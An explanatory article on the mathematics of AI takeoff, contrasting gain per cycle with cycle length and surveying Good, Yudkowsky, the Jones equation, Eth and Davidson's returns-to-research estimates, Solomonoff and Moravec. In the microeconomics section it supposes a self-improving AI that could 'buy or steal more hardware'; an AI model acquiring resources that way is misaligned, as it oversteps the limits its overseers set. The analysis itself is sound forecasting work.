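# Time in AI takeoff models: returns per unit of investment, cycle length and the "prompt critical" case

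## What is a takeoff model, and where can time enter it?

A takeoff model describes mathematically how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would improve once AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. "Takeoff" means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and its speed refers to how much calendar time the transition takes, which might be weeks or decades.

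Every takeoff model is built around a feedback loop in which an AI improvement increases the ability to make the next one. The loop can run through many channels, and Ord (2026) lists several in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from Oxford University's AI governance initiative. AI could design better chips or better tools for making them. It could make training the next model cheaper or more effective. It could also adjust its own weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or rewrite its harness (the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions). A new harness can be ready in seconds, while a new way of making chips can take decades.

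### Good's argument and its two missing numbers

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

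The argument leaves open how much better each machine is than the one before, and how long each design takes. Good thought the first machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, but he gave no timetable for its successors. In an earlier version of the argument, a lecture at IBM's research centre titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he expected only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many, because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near some critical size. That is a reason to expect a sudden start, but we can't infer from it how long one machine needs to design the next.

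Good's premises don't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes, and both matter. Suppose each new machine improves on its predecessor, but each improvement is only half as large as the last. The improvements then run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never exceeds 2, so machines can keep designing better machines forever without an intelligence explosion. Or suppose the improvements don't shrink, but each design takes fifteen years because it requires building factories and running slow experiments. Human intelligence then falls far behind, but over several human generations. Good's premises are compatible with both cases, and also with an explosion that takes less than a month.

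### Gain and generation time

Audio feedback illustrates the two missing numbers. A microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, an amplifier boosts it, and the speaker plays it again. The first number is how loud the sound is after each pass relative to the pass before, which determines whether it dies away or swells into a howl. The second is how long each pass takes, which together with the first determines how quickly this happens. In Ord's version, the microphone is 30 metres from the speaker, so the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound needs to cross the gap. In AI development, a step could last months or years.

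The *gain per cycle*, written k, is how much new improvement one unit of improvement produces after one trip round the loop. Suppose an AI system has a capability of 100 on some scale, and the first batch of improvement adds 10 points. If k is 0.9, the next batches add 9, 8.1 and 7.3 points, and capability approaches 200 without passing it. If k is exactly 1, every batch adds 10 points. If k is above 1, the loop sustains itself and each batch is larger than the last. With a k of 1.1, for example, the batches are 10, 11 and 12.1 points, so capability rises from 100 to 110, 121 and 133.1, which is growth of 10% per cycle.

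The *generation time*, or cycle time, written T, is the calendar time one trip round the loop takes. Ord borrows the term "generation time" from population growth, disease spread and nuclear chain reactions, where it is the average time between one birth, infection or fission and those that follow from it. He uses it even though some AI feedback loops would have no clearly separate generations of machines.

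Two more quantities follow from these. The *growth rate* is the proportional increase per unit of calendar time, and the *doubling time* is the time capability takes to double. When the gain is constant and above 1, every cycle takes equally long, and capability grows by the factor k each time (as it does in the example with a gain of 1.1), they are:

growth rate = ln(k) ÷ T

doubling time = T × ln(2) ÷ ln(k)

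Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both formulas include the gain and the generation time T, so neither can be calculated without T.

### Why the gain alone gives no date

When k = 1.1, a quantity grows 10% per cycle and doubles in about 7.3 cycles, since ln(2) is about 0.693 and ln(1.1) is about 0.0953. That is about 7.3 years if a cycle takes a year, or 7.3 weeks if it takes a week. The same calculation is extended in the table, with a gain of 1.1 in every row.

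| Length of one cycle | Doubling time | Growth over one year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 7.3 years | 1.1 times | about 72 years |
| One month | 7.3 months | 3.1 times | about 6 years |
| One week | 7.3 weeks | about 142 times | about 17 months |

Even someone who knew the gain exactly could not tell from it alone which row the world was in. The time left to respond is a working lifetime in the top row and less than a year and a half in the bottom row.

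Epidemiologists often make this distinction. Their counterpart of the gain is the reproductive number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, point out that this number describes spread from one generation of infections to the next, not how fast cases rise through time. The generation interval, the time between a person's infection and that of whoever infected them, links the two. If each case causes two more, new cases double every generation, and it matters for public health whether a generation lasts three days or three weeks. De Wit, Dellar and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, therefore calculate both the reproductive number and the doubling time for mosquito-borne viruses in the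 Netherlands, using the first for the risk that an outbreak takes hold and the second for how explosive it would be.

The formulas above assume that every trip round the loop takes equally long, but real trips vary. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives the general relation, in which the growth rate depends on the whole spread of generation times as well as their average. With a gain of 3 and an average cycle of one month, the doubling time is about 19 days if every cycle lasts exactly a month. If the lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short cycles and a few very long ones, it falls to between 10 and 11 days, because the early returns compound before the late ones arrive. At a gain of 1.1, the same change shortens the doubling time only from 7.3 months to 6.9. The average cycle time is therefore a decent guide to the growth rate when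 the gain is close to 1, but a poor one when the gain is large and the loops differ widely in length, as they do in AI development.

Doubling time, the figure people most often quote for AI progress, combines the gain per cycle with the generation time, so you can't infer either from doubling time alone. Ord gives the example of a loop that takes one second and doubles its input, and another that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Their doubling times are identical, but they would respond differently to the same obstacle. If some physical process imposed a minimum of two seconds per cycle, the one-second loop would slow to half its pace and the two-second loop would be unaffected.

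### Four kinds of growth

Takeoff models differ in the speed they predict and also in the shape of the curve. Four shapes come up again and again.

*Linear* growth adds the same amount in every period, as in 100, 110, 120, 130. A loop with a gain of exactly 1 and a steady cycle time produces linear growth.

*Exponential* growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time is constant. It can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" tends to mean "very fast". A savings account that pays 1% a year grows exponentially and takes about 70 years to double.

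In *super-exponential* growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and eventually passes any fixed level, so the growth overtakes every exponential. Ord imagines a measure of AI capability that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If this pattern continued for a year, the measure would reach about 310 times its starting value, whereas a constant 10% a month would roughly triple it.

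*Singular* growth reaches infinity at a finite date in the model. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, halving each time. Infinitely many doublings then take 24 months in total. On a graph, the curve bends up towards a vertical line at month 24 without crossing it. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and the word is used here in that sense, not the science-fiction one.

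Singular growth is only one kind of super-exponential growth, and other kinds are common. For example, a measure that grows 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on becomes enormous but still has a finite value on every date. Whether super-exponential growth is singular depends heavily on whether the generation time can keep shrinking.

Modellers typically expect a model with a singularity to stop matching reality at some point before the singularity's date, so that date is not a forecast of infinite intelligence. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes capability will go to infinity. Capability may reach a ceiling, just as a population grows exponentially only until food or space runs short. The model can still be useful before then. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting level, a singular curve might describe most of the growth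 better than an exponential, even though it is badly wrong at the end.

On some scales, measured capability could become infinite on a particular date. If we measure a system by the average time it runs between mistakes, for example, an infinite value would mean only that it had stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. The choice of scale can also change the shape of a growth curve. Progress in computer chess has been roughly linear in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength, but Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The gain, growth rate and doubling time therefore all depend on how we measure capability. The generation time is a number of days whatever scale we choose, so it seems a suitable basis for comparing loops whose outputs share no common scale.

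A curve's shape does not determine its speed either. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else. The curve keeps the shape it had under human researchers, but each year brings a decade's worth of progress. Most people would call this a fast takeoff, even though it involves no singularity.

### Where models put time, and where they leave it out

Some takeoff models do not include time. A *per-investment model* gives the return on a unit of research input, such as how much more efficient AI software becomes when the research effort behind it doubles, but not how long that return takes to arrive. This approach suits Good's argument, which Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recasts as a problem about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking power an AI gains by using its present thinking power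 to improve itself. One can use such a model to study whether the process speeds up or peters out as investment accumulates, but getting a date from it requires an added assumption about how quickly the investment is made and the returns arrive.

A *rate-based model* specifies how fast capability changes per unit of calendar time. In the simplest version, the rate of improvement is proportional to present capability, which gives exponential growth. Such a model produces dates, but it need not include a generation time, the delay before one improvement helps produce the next. The usual continuous equations treat this delay as zero. A modeller can include it explicitly, either by making today's progress depend on capability some months ago or by advancing the model in separate steps of a specified length.

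A takeoff model can therefore leave time out, include it as a rate, or include it as the length of a cycle. Two models with the same gain may still differ by a factor of fifty in how long growth takes, as in the table. This raises two questions. The first is whether a model that leaves time out loses only the dates, or might also lose some of its conclusions about whether runaway growth is possible. The second is whether a short cycle is enough for a fast takeoff. It is not enough if each cycle returns less than the one before, even if a cycle takes only an hour, just as a microphone close to its speaker will not howl if each sound comes back fainter. The standard comparison is a nuclear reactor, which becomes dangerous when the fast part of its chain reaction can sustain itself without waiting for the slow part, a condition called "prompt critical".

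## What do models based on returns per unit of investment show?

A per-investment model must specify what goes into research, what comes out, and how much of the output can be reinvested. This is simple for a company, which invests and earns dollars, but harder for an AI that improves itself, which invests and earns several different things. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky counts more computing power, faster computers and better cognitive algorithms as the investment. These yield cognitive labour (useful thinking), which can produce larger brains, faster brains or better designs for minds. He asks whether such returns can be sustained.

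Yudkowsky quotes a compact version of the condition from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" holds that making a system more intelligent by some amount makes the systems it can design more intelligent by the same amount, which is equivalent to a gain per cycle of 1.

Yudkowsky separates this question from whether the whole economy would speed up. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers run copies of scanned human brains, and concluded that it would double in a matter of months. But no agent in Hanson's model is smarter than the smartest human, so we can't use the model to predict what a smarter agent would invent.

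The word "microeconomics" is in the title because a self-improving AI would choose its investments. If faster chips stopped being worth the investment, it could work on algorithms instead, or buy or steal more hardware. Its progress therefore depends on the best return available at each point, and self-improvement can continue after one type of investment stops yielding returns.

### Three shapes of return

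Yudkowsky sets out three scenarios with different returns. In the "intelligence fizzle", the gain per cycle is below 1. The argument for it is that many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that invests work w in improving itself then gets back only log(w). If it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is 1,000 and the logarithms are base 10, the successive returns are 3, 3.0013 and 3.0013, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.

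This convergence depends on the assumption that each return adds only to the next round of work. In Yudkowsky's sequence, each round consists of the original 1,000 units plus the latest return. If each return instead added permanently to the AI's capacity, the total would rise by at least 3 units every round and pass 4,000 within a thousand rounds. Growth on the same logarithmic curve would then be far slower than exponential, but it would never stop.

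In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, the gain (the return per unit of investment) is slightly above 1, and growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the economy's thinking. The world economy is already full of intelligent people who reinvest what they earn and discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. One can argue that replacing brains with silicon would not fundamentally change this. A single AI would also contribute little compared with the billions of people already at work.

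In the "intelligence explosion", the gain is well above 1. Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution, where getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each step in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, we would expect the intervals to lengthen sharply. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. The intervals stand for the amount of natural selection, so time here measures the investment, not a delay before the return. He adds that humans could never reinvest the returns from agriculture, science or computing in larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make the equivalent investment, and he expects its growth curve to be sharply steeper as a result.

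A large return would not by itself make this last scenario fast. Yudkowsky adds the condition that the AI is "prompt critical", meaning that it can reinvest quickly, for example by rewriting its software, without first building chip factories.

Yudkowsky, who doesn't claim to know the right return curve, proposes that people on each side write down the one they believe in, so that others can test it against evolution, the history of computer chess or the progress of computer chips. He is less hopeful about predicting dates, and gives "when will an intelligence explosion occur?" as an example of a question we probably can't answer.

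### A payback time of sixteen years

The return on a dollar of investment can depend on how many years of gains are counted, as a simple business example shows. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman (2023) describes a manufacturer that spends its profits on research, becomes more efficient, earns more, and continues until it makes everything on Earth and settles other planets. Newman explains that no real company has done this because a dollar of research may return less than a dollar of profit. In his example, a firm spends $10 million a year on making widgets and pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the firm needs more than 16 years to recover the cost.

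The firm spends the $5 million once but gets $300,000 back every year, so the return per dollar depends on how many years we count. Over ten years, the firm gets back $3 million, or 60 cents per dollar, compared with $1.20 per dollar over twenty years and $3 over fifty. The ten-year figure implies that the feedback loop dies out, while the other two imply that it sustains itself, although the research and the factory are the same in each case.

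Describing the return as 6% a year would be more informative. Suppose the firm could always buy another $300,000 of yearly savings for another $5 million. If it reinvested everything it saved, its yearly savings would grow by 6% a year and double about every twelve years. That loop would sustain itself, but it would be much too slow to take over the world within a few years. Newman is right that the firm can't fund an accelerating loop in this way, but the 16-year payback alone doesn't show that the loop would fizzle out.

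Whether it fizzles depends on how the return changes from one round to the next. After the first improvement, the firm's costs are $9.7 million a year, so another 3% saves only $291,000. If the firm keeps making the same number of widgets, it can never save more than the $10 million a year it originally spent. But if lower prices bring in more customers, each percentage point can become worth more. A firm that spends $1 billion a year on manufacturing would take only two months to recover the same $5 million from a 3% improvement.

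Newman's case against an AI explosion depends on this kind of change in returns. He expects each improvement to become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the loop may converge even when AI systems are as good at research as elite humans. He also cites an estimate that staff account for only 18% of the cost of training a leading model, so replacing them all with cheap AI would free at most 18% of the budget. He thinks having a hundred times as many (virtual) researchers might matter more, but they would have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments.

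To find out whether a runaway loop is coming, Newman would first compare the pace of AI improvement with the growth in research spending. If progress continued only because spending grew exponentially, he would count that as evidence against takeoff. The comparison is useful, but this inference is too hasty, because progress might need exponentially growing research effort and still outpace it. In that case, a loop in which AI supplies the effort could accelerate.

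### The Jones equation and its threshold

Economists have an equation for this comparison. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain why technology improved steadily while the number of researchers multiplied. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the closely related idea of returns to research to study a world in which AI has taken over all AI research and the stock of computer hardware stays fixed. The question is whether better software alone could make progress go faster and faster. In the notation that Ord uses, the Jones equation is:

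dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful AI work we get from a given amount of computing. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or struggle to coordinate. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect.

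The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, which they call "fishing out". Its role is easier to see if we divide both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

When β is above zero, the growth rate that a constant research staff can achieve falls as A rises. If β is 1, for example, every doubling of A halves that rate. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially because the number of researchers grew exponentially along with the population.

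AI changes the equation because software can supply the labour. If C is the computing power devoted to research, the amount of AI labour is L = C × A. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

C is fixed, so the only thing on the right that changes is A. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ equals β, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the last. Dividing λ and β by β turns the condition for acceleration into:

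r = λ/β > 1

Here r is the *returns to research*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the cumulative research behind it doubles. When r is above 1, the AI workforce grows faster than the research problems get harder.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an example in which AI researchers only write papers, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers the hardware can run. Suppose the first doubling takes 2 papers. If the next two take 6 and 18, the work required triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the work grows by half each time while the workforce still doubles, so progress accelerates. Once these patterns have continued for a while, r is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

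Because A stands for efficiency, the equation describes more and cheaper AI labour, not smarter AI. Ord therefore suggests "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" as a better name for what it models. He sees the result as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would where that gave better returns.

### Two quantities called r

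Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt. Once AI supplies the labour, that exponent is 1 + λ − β. Both his r and Eth and Davidson's r pass 1 exactly when λ passes β, so the two always agree on whether growth accelerates. Their values differ, however, and we can convert one into the other only if we also know β:

Ord's exponent = 1 + β × (r − 1)

For example, λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2 give returns to research of 1.5, and so do λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. Ord's exponent is 1.1 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Once software is about a thousand times more efficient, the growth rate has doubled in the first case and quadrupled in the second. The returns to research therefore determine whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply.

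### How time drops out of r

The Jones equation contains time, since dA/dt is a speed, but r does not. The time disappears when we relate A to the total research done so far, which is easiest to follow when λ is 1. The equation then rearranges to:

A^β = (starting value of A)^β + β × δ × (total research done)

The parameter r has no unit of time, whatever the value of λ. When λ is 1, a thousand researcher-years raise A to the same level whether ten people work for a century or a thousand people work for a year. When λ is below 1, the thousand people achieve less because they duplicate more work. At a λ of 0.5, they achieve only a tenth of what the ten do.

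Time also cancels out when researchers estimate r from data. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the methods, the simplest of which is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research input. Both rates are per year, so the years cancel. If a field's research effort doubles every two years and its efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. It is still 2 if those doublings take twenty and ten years respectively. Likewise, in Eth and Davidson's example, r would be the same whether an AI researcher needed a year or a minute to write a paper.

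### Estimates of r

Because the definition of r doesn't involve time, we can try to measure r while humans still do the research. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues worked when they wrote their survey. They also use their own rough figures for algorithms in general and Davidson's earlier estimates for hardware.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
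|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation method) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using training data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a class of logic puzzles) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computer hardware over its history | about 7 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of the software fields measured here. Epoch compared growth in the number of researchers who had published on both computer vision and deep learning with the fall in computing needed to train a system to a given standard. The central estimate of r, 1.4, is above the threshold, but the 5th to 95th percentile range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data don't rule out a fizzle. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that r for large language models is at least as high.

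These data measure how efficiently systems are trained, whereas the argument about the AI workforce depends on how efficiently they run. The difference may not matter much, because OpenAI found that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

The figure for algorithms in general is much less reliable. It comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson advise treating it with particular caution.

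They then adjust the estimates upwards, to a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. They think that combining better training methods with other gains, such as fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and methods that make models run faster, could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that counting new capabilities as well as efficiency could plausibly double it again. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers made the past gains while their computing power was growing rapidly. Under these conditions, they put the probability of a software intelligence explosion between 30% and 60%, provided that society does nothing to prevent it. Their range for r includes the threshold, and where that range falls depends at least as much on the adjustments as on the measurements.

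### Why r is hard to measure

The adjustment for hardware matters because growing computing power can make human research look more productive than it was. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 20% a year and their computing power by 60%. Suppose also that each 1% of extra labour eventually adds 0.5% to software efficiency, and each 1% of extra computing adds 0.3%. Efficiency then grows by 28% a year, with 10% from the labour and 18% from the computing. Someone who counted only the researchers would divide 28 by 20 and report an r of 1.4.

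These numbers are invented, but they show that an estimate of 1.4 is compatible with a fizzle. In a software-only loop, computing power no longer grows by 60% a year. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Even if the number of experiments rises as fast as efficiency does, the combined return in the example is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is still below 1. Eth and Davidson also hope that AI researchers would waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones. They acknowledge that a better model would treat labour and computing as separate inputs.

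Estimates of r also depend on which researchers are counted. In an example from Erdil and colleagues, the relevant input to chess software might be the few people who work on leading chess engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. If efficiency and the narrow group both grow by 40% a year while the broad group grows by 10%, r is 1 when measured with the narrow group and 4 with the broad one. Ideas also come from outside the field. The chess engine Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks, and counting chess programmers probably misses much of the research behind that jump.

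Better statistics may not settle the matter. According to Erdil and colleagues, researchers often find that no available measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect. The records are too short and noisy to show how much research contributes, so this finding doesn't mean that research is useless. An r of 1.4 from such data is better than a guess, but I would not treat it as strong evidence that the true value is above 1.

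The form of the equation is uncertain too. Eth and Davidson assume that each doubling of cumulative research yields a fixed number of doublings in software. They support this with "experience curves" from manufacturing, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles, as they have for solar panels and transistors over several decades. Those curves measure production, not research. Eth and Davidson say their assumption is one of the likelier sources of a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

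The value of r also can't stay constant forever. There must be some limit to what software can do on fixed hardware, and r falls to zero at that limit because further research no longer helps. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for the limit to be just above human level. Humans were the first species intelligent enough to do science, and the first AI systems able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up. If so, r could stay above 1 for a long time, but we can't determine how long from an estimate based on today's data.

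### Acceleration without a date

If we knew r and it stayed constant, we could tell whether progress would accelerate, hold steady or slow down once AI supplied the research labour. That would answer the question about diminishing returns that Good's argument left open. We still couldn't tell how fast progress would be, because the pace in the growth-rate equation depends on the term δ × C^λ, which has no effect on r. If that term were fifty times larger, every doubling would take a fiftieth of the time, but the lengths of the doublings relative to one another would stay the same.

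Progress can therefore be slow even when r is above 1. With r at 1.5 and λ at 1, if the first doubling of efficiency takes forty years, the second still takes more than thirty. Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year if r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month. People would have less time to react during that year than at the start of the forty-year doubling, even though only the case with r above 1 is an accelerating takeoff.

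The threshold also relies on the usual assumption that efficiency gains add to the AI workforce immediately. In practice, developers may first have to spend months training a new model. Eth and Davidson treat training time as a separate obstacle because nothing in r can represent it.

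## What changes when the loop is written as a rate per unit of time?

To turn returns into a speed, we multiply the progress that a unit of research yields by the amount of research that gets done in a year:

progress per year = progress per unit of research × research per year

Per-investment models estimate only the first factor on the right. When λ is 1, so that adding researchers doesn't make each one less productive, a thousand people get the same improvement from a given number of researcher-years as ten people do, but a hundred times sooner. The returns per unit of investment don't limit how much research can be done in a year, so the speedup could just as well be ten or a million.

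The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same conversion in his book *Superintelligence*. An online reading group's guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives his equation as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which a system gets smarter is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Dividing by recalcitrance is the same as multiplying by the return on effort. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The equation allows all three because it contains no numbers. It is useful for separating how much effort there will be from how much that effort will achieve. In a takeoff, the AI supplies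 more and more of the effort, so optimization power grows as the system gets smarter.

### An example with r = 1.2

Suppose λ is 1 and the returns to research, r, are 1.2, which is slightly above the threshold for acceleration. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, times as much research as the one before. But each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or about 0.89, times as long as the last.

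If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 10.7 months, the third 9.5 and the tenth 4.2. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into a finite time:

1 + 0.891 + 0.891² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.891) ≈ 9.2

The model therefore reaches infinity after about nine years. If the first doubling takes a month and r is the same, it does so after about nine months. The table gives the totals for other values of r, with λ still at 1.

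| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Total if the first doubling takes a year | Total if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 31 years | 31 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9.2 years | 9.2 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.8 years | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 years | 3.4 months |

The totals also depend on λ. If r is 1.2 but λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take about 18 times as long as the first.

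The acceleration makes less difference at the start than the word "singularity" suggests. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes one year, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in 6.3 years, compared with ten years if every doubling took a year.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations

Computer scientists wrote rate-based models of takeoff long before anyone applied the Jones equation to AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two quantities. One is c, the size of the computer science community, with AI systems included and the human community counted as 1. The other is x, the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. His equations are:

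dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = g × c

R is the rate of spending on AI. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community. The constant g (Solomonoff's A) is about 0.173, so computing power per dollar doubles every four years when humans do all the research. Once AI research capacity equals human capacity, c is 2 and the doubling takes two years.

Adding computer scientists makes the price of computing fall faster, and cheaper computing lets a given budget buy more artificial computer scientists. Solomonoff found that c reaches infinity after 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Solving his equations exactly gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier. Cutting the budget, R, by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times as long, because the same money buys more computing every year.

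His central case was the 11-year one, which assumed spending of $10 million a year when ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, cost $100 million. He remarked that infinity was "a bit high", but thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those years. He warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are no longer valid. He thought the weak point in his own equations was the falling cost of computing, which had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

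Ord gives a simpler version of the idea, in which AI supplies all the labour behind Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) and spending plays no part. Each doubling of computer speed makes the AI researchers run twice as fast, so if the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … adds up to four years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec asked what such a process would look like while humans were still contributing. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, so that V = e^W. If humans alone add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add to it as well, in proportion to their speed, the equation becomes:

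dW/dt = 1 + V

Here 1 is the human contribution and V is the computers' contribution. For a long time V is tiny, and the curve looks like ordinary exponential growth. V then becomes infinite, at the singularity, exactly one original doubling time after it matches the human contribution. If that doubling time was 18 months, computers do a tenth as much as humans about five years before the singularity and match them only 18 months before it. Someone who looked only at the growth curve would therefore get little warning.

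Moravec considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. He tried weaker assumptions and found that most of them still led to a singularity. For example, if V grows as the square of W, the model reaches infinity on a finite date. If V is proportional to W, growth is exponential.

Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, since returns would diminish and more computers and people would be harder to coordinate (his comments are preserved in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a mailing-list post by the economist Robin Hanson; Hanson 1999). Diminishing returns and coordination problems are roughly what β and λ stand for in the Jones equation. Moravec's weaker assumptions allow for some of this, but we can't tell from them whether the real losses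 are small enough for a singularity.

### How close to exponential can a singularity be?

Moravec returned to this borderline four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, so that a large n means an exponent slightly above 1:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

If x starts at 1, the solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite when t equals n. The example with r = 1.2 has an exponent of 7/6, so n is 6. If growth starts at a rate of 100% a year, x becomes infinite after six years. This takes one year with an exponent of 2 and a thousand years with an exponent of 1.001. Growth can be fast even when the singularity is distant. With an exponent of 1.001, x at first doubles about every eight months, almost exactly as in exponential growth at the same starting rate.

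Some equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if x starts at 1 and dx/dt = x × (1 + ln x), then x is about 5.6 after one unit of time, 595 after two and 190 million after three. If we square the logarithm, x becomes infinite after about 1.57 units, when the version without the square has only reached 45. A small change in the equation can therefore determine whether a singularity occurs, and no one has data precise enough to tell such equations apart.

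Ray Kurzweil preferred the version with a plain logarithm. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reports that he told Moravec an exponent above 1 was hard to justify theoretically. He compared knowledge to a network, whose value to each user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. He also tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed unlikely. The second reason is weak because, as Sandberg points out, a singular model can be useful well before it breaks down.

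### Engineers who run on their own chips

Solomonoff and Moravec assume that research speeds up when computers do. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed testing this kind of assumption by adding something to the output of a process and seeing how much the process's speed changes.

He begins with someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. Their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. An unexpected $10,000 would make no lasting difference to their income, because they would spend that too. Someone who always invests half of any money they find would invest half of the same windfall, which would raise their income, and then invest half of the extra income, which would raise it again.

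People sometimes argue that Moore's law already feeds on itself because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky guesses that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, the next doubling would take perhaps 19 months instead of 18, which would make the feedback very weak. One commenter replied that modern chips are so complex that engineers could not simulate them on old hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Neither of them had figures from inside a chip company.

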